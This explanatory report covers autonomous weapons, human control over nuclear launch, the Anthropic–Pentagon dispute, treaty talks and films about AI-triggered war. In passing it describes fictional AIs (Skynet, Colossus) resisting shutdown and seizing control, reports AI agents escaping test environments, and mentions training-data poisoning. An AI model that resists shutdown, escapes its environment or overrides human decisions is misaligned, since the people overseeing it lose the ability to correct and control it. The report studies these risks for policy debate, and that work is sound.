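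People also attack civilians deliberately. A United Nations commission found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and that the attacks were crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on video and intended to harm them, so having a human in the loop did not protect the victims.

An autonomous drone limited to attacking tanks might have spared people in Kherson, but commanders who wanted to terrorise the city could have set it to attack people instead. The operators' videos also gave investigators evidence of intent, which would be harder to find if a machine had chosen the victims. No public study compares how often people and autonomous weapons choose the wrong target by mistake in similar conditions, so the claim that machines would make fewer mistakes is plausible but unproven.

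### The case against it

The ICRC's main concern is that users can't predict and limit an autonomous weapon's actions well enough to obey the laws of war. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A drone that correctly recognises a tank may be unable to judge whether destroying it is worth the likely deaths in the house next door. Enemies will also try to deceive the drone. Decoy tanks would only waste drones, but an army that moved its equipment in civilian trucks might lead the other side to broaden its target description to include ordinary trucks.

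Defenders of autonomy reply that commanders can make these judgements beforehand. If they send the drone only where there are no houses, its attack won't require weighing the deaths of residents. This is a good answer for a warship at sea or an empty stretch of front, if the commander's information is still correct when the drone arrives. It works badly in a city, where the commander would need to anticipate thousands of situations.

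It also works badly when the targets are people. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but to a sensor they may look like any other soldier. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A pilot watching a blurry video may also miss a surrender, but the pilot can at least look for one, and a soldier on the ground can try to signal to the pilot.

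It may also be difficult to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The commander may not have intended the deaths, the operator may not have known about them, and the programmer may have written the software years earlier. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a court might not be able to convict anyone. Defenders reply that the state remains responsible for its weapons, and that a commander who releases a drone over a crowded market is reckless whether or not he chose the victim. Written limits on the target, area and time would help investigators see what the commander had approved, but would help less if he had followed every rule and the software failed.

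According to A News, the United Nations human rights office warned before the November conference that armed groups and criminals could get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A ban would not stop a determined group from adapting a commercial drone, but it could keep states from producing such weapons in large numbers and losing control of some of them. The risk of escalation also differs from weapon to weapon. A drone that sinks a neutral country's warship could bring that country into the war, a greater risk of escalation than if a drone destroys the wrong truck, tragic as that would be.

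These objections are strongest against weapons that target people or operate among civilians, and weakest against weapons that stop missiles, where the military need is greatest. A single rule for all of them would either deprive ships of missile defences or leave civilians exposed. The hardest cases fall between these two groups, such as a drone that hunts for vehicles just behind a front line.

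### What the Pentagon and Congress did in 2026

The revised targeting manual, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it, describes a future change from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. According to NDTV, it says that humans now initiate actions and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. When journalists asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be consistent with the manual, since the official was describing current practice, but "critical" leaves room for exempting decisions that officials consider less important.

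On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. He also gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have been published by early December, although the Pentagon could have completed one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting manual. AI could respect the chain of command without a human approving each strike, because a commander can properly order a drone to attack any tank in an area.

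The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending Trump a nominee to lead it. The command should be able to begin work by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

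The command remains a proposal. Vincent writes that creating it requires a law, while the National Law Review says that the president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress. The Review adds that the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate defence bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Neither plan would itself change who must authorise an attack. But a force built around thousands of cheap drones would have too few pilots to steer each one, which would make it harder for people to keep approving every target.

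Some senators want the law to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, that Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had added a provision for this to the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a provision in the Senate's version becomes law only if it survives in the final bill.

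The headline about Kelly's provision uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which could be compatible with approving a type of target in advance. In March, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which sounds stricter. It would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. A commander could still claim to have authorised every killing by approving the area and the type of target, and the courts would have to decide whether that counts as authorisation.

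### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted its contracts to permit "all lawful uses". That phrase could cover weapons that choose their own targets, because American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. After negotiations broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026 and barred its products from defence contracts.

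According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Because this objection rests on current reliability, better models could in principle answer it. Anthropic also claimed that the government was punishing it for its views, violating its right to free speech.

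The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on software that might refuse a lawful order. Claude had already declined some requests from government users, including work on threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The officials also objected in principle to a private company having a say in military decisions.

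Both sides were arguing about reliability, but Anthropic feared that a model would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that it would fail to act when it should. The "always/never" requirement in nuclear planning addresses the same two dangers. The Pentagon is right that commanders need to know what their software will do, and that elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But a supplier that knows its product well may have good reason to refuse a use it thinks the product is unfit for, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model without barring its contractors from using Claude.

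Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no real basis for expecting it to sabotage its models. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it saw the dispute as being about contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly restricting its product.

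Neither court had to decide whether an AI model is reliable enough to choose targets. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, and the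 exclusion upheld in September remains in place.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to the chair in the United Nations transcript, they include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC had already objected that the July draft did not ban weapons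 that target people and no longer included an earlier limit to objects that are military by nature.

The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia had argued in September that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

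The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have until 2028 to develop an instrument, and they will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because governments agreed to develop an instrument without committing to follow it.

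A large majority of countries want binding rules. In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to A News. They could write a treaty outside the current talks, as many governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 when talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. The mine treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might also lack the countries most able to build them, and some members might leave when they felt threatened.

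## What governments have promised about nuclear launch, and what the promises leave open

Governments have found it easier to make promises about nuclear launch than about autonomous weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea appear not to have. None of these pledges is a treaty. Some cover only the final decision to launch, while others also cover the warnings and advice that inform it.

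### What the pledges cover

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" a decision includes detecting an attack, judging what it is and drawing up possible responses. "Executing" it includes everything between the leader's order and the launch. As Shanahan notes, the paper does not mention AI, so the promise also applies to older kinds of automation. In 2024 the three countries and Pakistan endorsed almost the same words in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea.

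The table compares the main statements, which the Arms Control Association has collected.

| Statement | Key words | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons? | Covers carrying it out? | Covers the information behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | No |
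| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Takes for granted that the president decides | Yes | No |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Implied | Yes | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | Unclear | No |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT conference | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
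| Russia, report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan, statement to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes | Only through the 2024 Blueprint | Only through the 2024 Blueprint |

The proposed American dead hand shows why the wording matters. In automatic mode, it would order a response the president had chosen months earlier. A defender could argue that this satisfied the Biden–Xi statement, because a person had made the decision in advance. It would be much harder to reconcile with section 1638 or the 2026 American report, because nobody would act when the system carried the decision out.

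Section 1638 is the only item in the table that a legislature has passed into law. But it is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, and it concerns what happens after the president has decided. If faulty software convinced a president that an attack was under way, and officers carried out the launch order by hand, they would still have complied with Section 1638. In 2023, members of Congress proposed a firmer rule that would have banned spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but the bill did not become law.

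The American report of May 2026 repeats the earlier policy with a small change. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration promised one "in all cases" but left out the reference to critical actions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and it probably is. Still, the older wording suggests that a person must be involved in each important step, while one officer reviewing the finished briefing might satisfy the newer wording. Both versions cover decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it, so they also seem to rule out a machine that could halt a nuclear strike by itself.

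Russia's wording is broad but vague. A "decisive role" need not be the only one, and the promise of strict oversight by top leaders could fit a system like Perimeter, if those leaders turned it on in a crisis and left the rest to others. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces as calling it "currently impractical" to replace a person in the decision. His reason was that specialists had not yet fully studied AI even for routine tasks. That objection depends on the current state of research, so it leaves Russia free to change its mind.

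Even the broadest pledges don't specify what the person has to do. An analyst who reads only a computer's summary of 300 intelligence reports is still involved in informing the president, as is one who reads all 300. Su and colleagues found that states had not worked out which actions must be left to humans, and that states define nuclear command and control differently. The American definition covers warning, planning, decisions and the direction of forces, whereas the Chinese term refers mainly to software for technical command systems.

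### The UN resolution

In December 2025 most of the world's governments tried to set a common standard through UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and asked them to explain voluntarily, as far as security allows, how they put the policies into practice. The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands".

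Mexico had proposed the text, and the Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The three governments that had promised human involvement in "informing and executing" decisions all voted against the text.

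*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan argued that the text left out dangers beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

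The Western complaint is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament. But a government can believe AI would improve its warning systems and still accept a demand for human control over them, so the complaint doesn't fully explain a vote against the resolution. RSIS suggests the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The request to publish policies and explain how they work would certainly have created such expectations. Russia's argument is weaker, because experts from the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers had already met online to discuss AI in June 2024.

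The United States also objected more broadly to international rules on AI. On the same day, it voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to five. The American delegation warned that the general text could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). France and Britain neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, which suggests that they objected specifically to the nuclear text.

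According to Su and colleagues, officials from some countries without nuclear weapons worried in private meetings that promises of human control might make it seem legitimate for a human to order nuclear use. The United States therefore dropped a sentence on nuclear weapons from a declaration on military AI that it was asking other states to join in 2023. The General Assembly addressed the same worry by making its demand apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

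### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He added that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

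The Chinese account is more general. Rediff (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a recommendation from Xi about all AI, and the account does not mention a joint commitment on military decisions. Xi had already used the same phrase at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

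The two accounts don't contradict each other, and Bessent may have been describing a part of the conversation that Beijing chose not to publish. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so he is unlikely to want a binding version.

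Bessent's wording covers more than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it would require less human control. A person can be "involved" in an operation by watching a machine carry it out, which would put them "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". "Major" would presumably include a nuclear launch, but it might exclude a drone strike that starts a war. The Biden–Xi statement is firmer, and China agreed to it publicly, so it remains the better evidence of what Beijing accepts.

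### Free to decide, but on whose picture?

Suppose a rival's mobile missile launchers leave their bases during a crisis. One program detects them in satellite photographs, another summarises intercepted messages, a third combines both with other intelligence, and a language model drafts the president's briefing. One message among thousands shows that the launchers are on a scheduled exercise, but the summary leaves it out. No machine has the power to launch, and the president can wait, ask questions or refuse to act, but he doesn't know that the message exists.

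If each of the four programs had a 2% chance of losing or distorting something essential, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so about 8% of the time. A president who kept every promise about the final decision could still order a nuclear strike because of such an error. The pledges that cover "informing" a decision are meant to prevent this, but a government might satisfy them by having an analyst approve each summary, without anyone looking for what the summary left out.

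Presidents have always depended on other people's summaries, and those people make mistakes too. Supporters of AI can fairly point out that software might have connected the photographs of the Soviet ship that American analysts failed to link in 1962. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries more that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what they read. An adviser who knew a claim came from a language model could ask to see the original message.

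The problem also extends well beyond nuclear command. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has focused its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, including in recent operations in Iran. A nuclear crisis would probably grow out of a conventional one, so these tools could shape a president's view of the enemy before anyone thought of the decision as nuclear.

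For this reason, some analysts think the pledges are aimed at the wrong danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, but that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. That seems right about the greater danger today, although Perimeter shows that a government can see advantages in at least partly automating launch. Leaders who don't want to automate launch give up little by pledging not to, and the pledge could give officials a reason to refuse if a later leader wanted to.

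### The case for AI in warning and planning

General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that US Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that the AI would remain under human authority. The Federation of American Scientists, which also warns of the risks, accepts that AI could give leaders more time. Software can also help keep warheads safe and check that other countries are obeying arms-control agreements.

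Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, makes a bolder case for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He agrees that no computer should decide to use nuclear weapons or choose targets. But he wants the Pentagon to build models of how Chinese leaders think, so that planners can estimate how China would respond to an attack. If the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons, for example, a model might give these chances:

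- 68% that China would attack American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons
- 20% that it would do nothing
- 10% that it would destroy the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2% that it would strike Hawaii with one

Peters invented these figures to show how such a model might help. They add up to a 12% chance of a nuclear response. A planner who expected a conventional reply might have ignored that risk. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

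This argument depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, which is hard to check. To find out whether responses that a model rates at 10% happen about one time in ten, testers would need dozens of similar crises between nuclear powers, and there haven't been that many. Human experts' forecasts have the same problem, but officers may trust a figure such as 68% more than a colleague's hunch because it looks like a measurement. In Payne's wargames, language models sometimes badly underestimated how violent an opponent's next move would be. That kind of error would matter most here, because a planner who saw a 2% chance of a violent response instead of 12% might go ahead with the attack. It would be safer to use Peters' models to find responses that planners had overlooked than to estimate probabilities.

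### The case for limits

Shanahan argues that language models are too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, though he doesn't want to stop the military from using AI. He wants officials to disclose any use of language models in assessments that help to develop nuclear options. He wrote this in September 2025, and models have since become more accurate, although tests of AI agents show much smaller gains in consistency. Disclosure would be useful even with a very good model, because a president would know which claims to question, and it would take one line in a briefing.

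He also expects errors to spread between connected systems, and enemies to introduce some deliberately. An attacker could tamper with the data used to train a model, or fake a recording of a general announcing an attack. A person at the end of the chain would struggle to notice the error, because several systems might repeat it.

SIPRI's researchers describe a danger that the pledges don't cover. AI may help a country find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. A rival that feared losing them would have more reason to fire on warning, which would leave its leaders less time to check whether an attack was real. The risk of accidental war could therefore rise even if both countries kept a human in the loop.

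The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes automated retaliatory launch as too risky to allow, and fully autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons as highly risky. (The Initiative is an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.) Su and colleagues propose an international ban on nuclear-armed autonomous vehicles, partly because no country is thought to operate one yet. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could be an early example. A person might order its launch, as the Biden–Xi wording requires, but the weapon would then have to navigate across an ocean on its own.

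Neither camp would let a machine decide, and Peters quotes Shanahan's warning that speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement is likely to do more harm than good. The camps differ mainly over whether a language model should help choose between nuclear options. Shanahan has the better argument for now, because a planner who does without the model loses a forecast that nobody can test, while one who relies on it may pass a serious error to a president who has minutes to decide.

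### Five safeguards, and who could check them

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. Such agreements would be hard to check because inspectors can't count human control the way they count missiles. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's weapons. A government could show foreign visitors a room where an officer has to turn a key, then change the software the next day to remove that requirement.

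Independent sensors would expose many false alarms, but they would not reveal the purpose of a real missile. They could also expose false alarms from an AI model, provided the model had not handled the sensors' data. Outsiders can verify part of this safeguard, because they can track satellites and see large radars in satellite photographs. They can't tell whether officers see the satellite and radar data separately or only after software has merged them. Each country has an interest in its rival's sensors working well, which makes this safeguard a promising subject for cooperation.

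A one-way data link is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, for example by putting a light source at one end of a cable and only a detector at the other. A warning system could send its data through the link to an AI tool for analysis. Neither a fault in the tool nor a hacker who had taken it over could use the link to alter the original data or send a launch order. In 1979 a simulated attack reached NORAD's live screens, and a similar link could carry live data to a test centre without letting simulated data travel back. But the link would still carry false data in the permitted direction, and it would not stop an officer from believing whatever the tool reported. An inspector could check the device quickly, but proving that no other connection existed would mean searching the whole network, which a nuclear-armed state is very unlikely to let a rival do.

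Fail-safe reviews look for dangers that nobody has noticed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes them as regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might allow accidental or unauthorised use. It calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that take AI into account, because earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it properly. A good review might discover that a language model's summaries were being used in warning briefings. But it would describe the system only as it was on one date, and a software update could make its findings obsolete.

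A foreign government could confirm that a review had taken place but would rarely see the results, because they would amount to a list of weaknesses. Legislators with security clearance could see far more, as Senators Hart and Goldwater did after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes similar oversight of AI, through independent audits and regular reports from military officials. This would work best in countries whose legislatures can challenge the armed forces, and much less well in Russia or China.

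Longer decision time would help against almost any kind of false warning, whether software or people caused it. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, but governments seem to be doing the opposite. Su and colleagues find that states are more committed to launch on warning than before, and American officials believe that China may be adopting it.

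India and Pakistan show how little time leaders can have to decide on a nuclear launch. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistani targets, including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had reason to stress the danger, but the short distances make his claim plausible. Software could not make 45 seconds long enough for a proper discussion. Pakistan could gain time only if it could absorb a strike and respond afterwards.

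No one can verify a promise to wait, because a leader can break it in a moment. Physical changes are easier to check. If a country stored its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could confirm it, and satellites might notice trucks bringing the warheads back. Some analysts cited by Su and colleagues fear that India is moving in the opposite direction by keeping missiles in sealed canisters, which allow it to fit the warheads in advance.

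Communication between rivals could stop a government from mistaking an accident or a test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could update their hotlines for crises involving AI, tell each other which uses of AI they find most threatening, and agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave near each other's forces. A country could explain over a hotline that a drone had malfunctioned, although its rival might not believe it.

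These exchanges are the easiest of the safeguards to verify, since each side knows whether the other answered the phone or sent a notice. Neither side has to reveal how its command system works. But faked voices and video could make a genuine message harder to trust, so a modern hotline would need a reliable way to confirm who was speaking. Officials would also have to pass the message on, which Russian officials failed to do with Norway's notice in 1995.

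## How films are used in the argument, and whether they change minds or policy

Far more people have watched a computer start a nuclear war in a film than have read a government's pledge on nuclear launch. Generals, senators and campaigners use films to explain what they want or fear, and some people credit films with changing government policy. Some evidence supports that claim, but it is weaker than the best-known stories suggest.

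### What people use the films for

A film gives a speaker an example the audience already knows. Perimeter takes several paragraphs to explain, but a speaker can refer to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* in a few words. When Schwartz and Horowitz wrote about automated nuclear threats in August 2026, they mentioned that machine and Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. They then told readers that "this is not science fiction" and described Perimeter. The doomsday machine is a good comparison because both are Soviet systems built to retaliate when the country's leaders might be unable to. Skynet is a poor comparison because it decides that humanity is its enemy, which Perimeter can't do.

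Films also make a failure easier to imagine. Nobody has seen a nuclear war begin by accident, and a yearly chance of 0.05% doesn't help most people picture one. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote the film, recalls that General Hartinger of NORAD loved its message about keeping humans in the loop. Lasker says Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out to save time. Hartinger mentioned the false alarms and added, "I sleep well at night knowing that I'm in charge." Lasker was remembering a conversation from about 40 years earlier, so the words may not be exact. If Lasker is right, though, a serving general welcomed the film because it supported him in an argument he was already having.

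People can also use films to make an opponent's idea sound absurd. Critics of the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed gave their replies titles such as "Strangelove redux" and "Whither Skynet". O'Brien followed his Skynet joke with detailed objections about warning time, so he wasn't using it to avoid the argument. But the name "Skynet" misdescribes the proposal, in which a computer would choose among responses that a president had already approved.

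Officials also cite films to dismiss fears about their own plans. General Cotton promised that Strategic Command would never have a WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, which he called "that AI machine that everyone is scared about". According to TWZ, he contrasted it with the software he wanted, which would sort surveillance data and track the condition of his forces.

### What goes wrong in five films

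Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe* came out later in 1964 than *Dr. Strangelove* and tells a similar story without the jokes. An electrical fault sends an attack code to a group of American bombers. Soviet jamming keeps the military from recalling them in time. When the president reaches the crew by radio, they ignore him, because they have been taught that an enemy could imitate his voice. They destroy Moscow. To convince the Soviets that it was an accident and prevent a wider war, the president orders an American bomber to destroy New York.

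In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles so that no frightened or angry person can misuse them. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and links with it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until they restore it. Colossus then takes over the world to carry out its instruction to prevent war.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is mostly about a robot assassin from the future, sent after Skynet started a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. The 1991 sequel explains how Skynet was able to start it: "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires at Russia, expecting the Russian response to kill its operators.

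| Film | What starts the disaster or near-disaster | Why people struggle to stop it | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* | Rogue officer | Retaliation is automatic and nobody can switch it off | Perimeter, if its officers can't refuse |
| *Fail Safe* | Faulty part | The crew's training tells them to ignore a spoken recall | The faulty chip of June 1980 |
| *WarGames* | Confused program, after a teenager starts a game | The program controls the screens, and the silos have no crews | The test data of November 1979 |
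| *Colossus* | Hostile machine that takes its instructions too far | It has no off switch and punishes interference | None |
| *The Terminator* | Hostile machine | It treats an attempt to switch it off as an attack | None |

The real false alarms resemble *Fail Safe* and *WarGames* much more than *The Terminator*. AI agents have since got out of test environments and affected real systems, so a program that exceeds its instructions is no longer only fiction. But nobody had given those agents control of nuclear weapons, and a fault or a bad instruction can cause harm without any hostility.

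Of the five films, *Fail Safe* most challenges the view that a human in the loop is enough. Its bomber crews could turn back at any time, but they carry on because they have learned to treat any doubt about the order as an enemy trick, much as the Patriot crews in Iraq had learned to trust their system.

Supporters of automation could fairly object that the films are a biased sample. The characters who automate a launch often have sensible reasons, such as crews who won't turn their keys or leaders who might act in anger, but the plot depends on something going wrong. If the dead hand deterred the enemy from attacking, there would be little story to tell. A film can show how a system might fail, but not how often it would fail or how many attacks it would prevent.

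### Reagan, WarGames and the 1984 directive

The most ambitious claim about any of these films is about computer security. The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) that "movies rarely influence public policy" but that *WarGames* had directly influenced Washington's policies on cyberattacks and computer surveillance.

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Its co-writer Lawrence Lasker had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan; the Reagans had often come to his parents' dinner parties when he was a boy. On 8 June, Reagan met senior officials and members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviets. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, he put down his notes, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the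 Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on computer and telecommunications security.

Other evidence supports the outline of this story. Kaplan says sixteen members of Congress attended the meeting, and *Attendance at Meeting with the President* (Turner and Oglesby, 1983) also lists sixteen. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, recalls that the president later brought it up with members of Congress.

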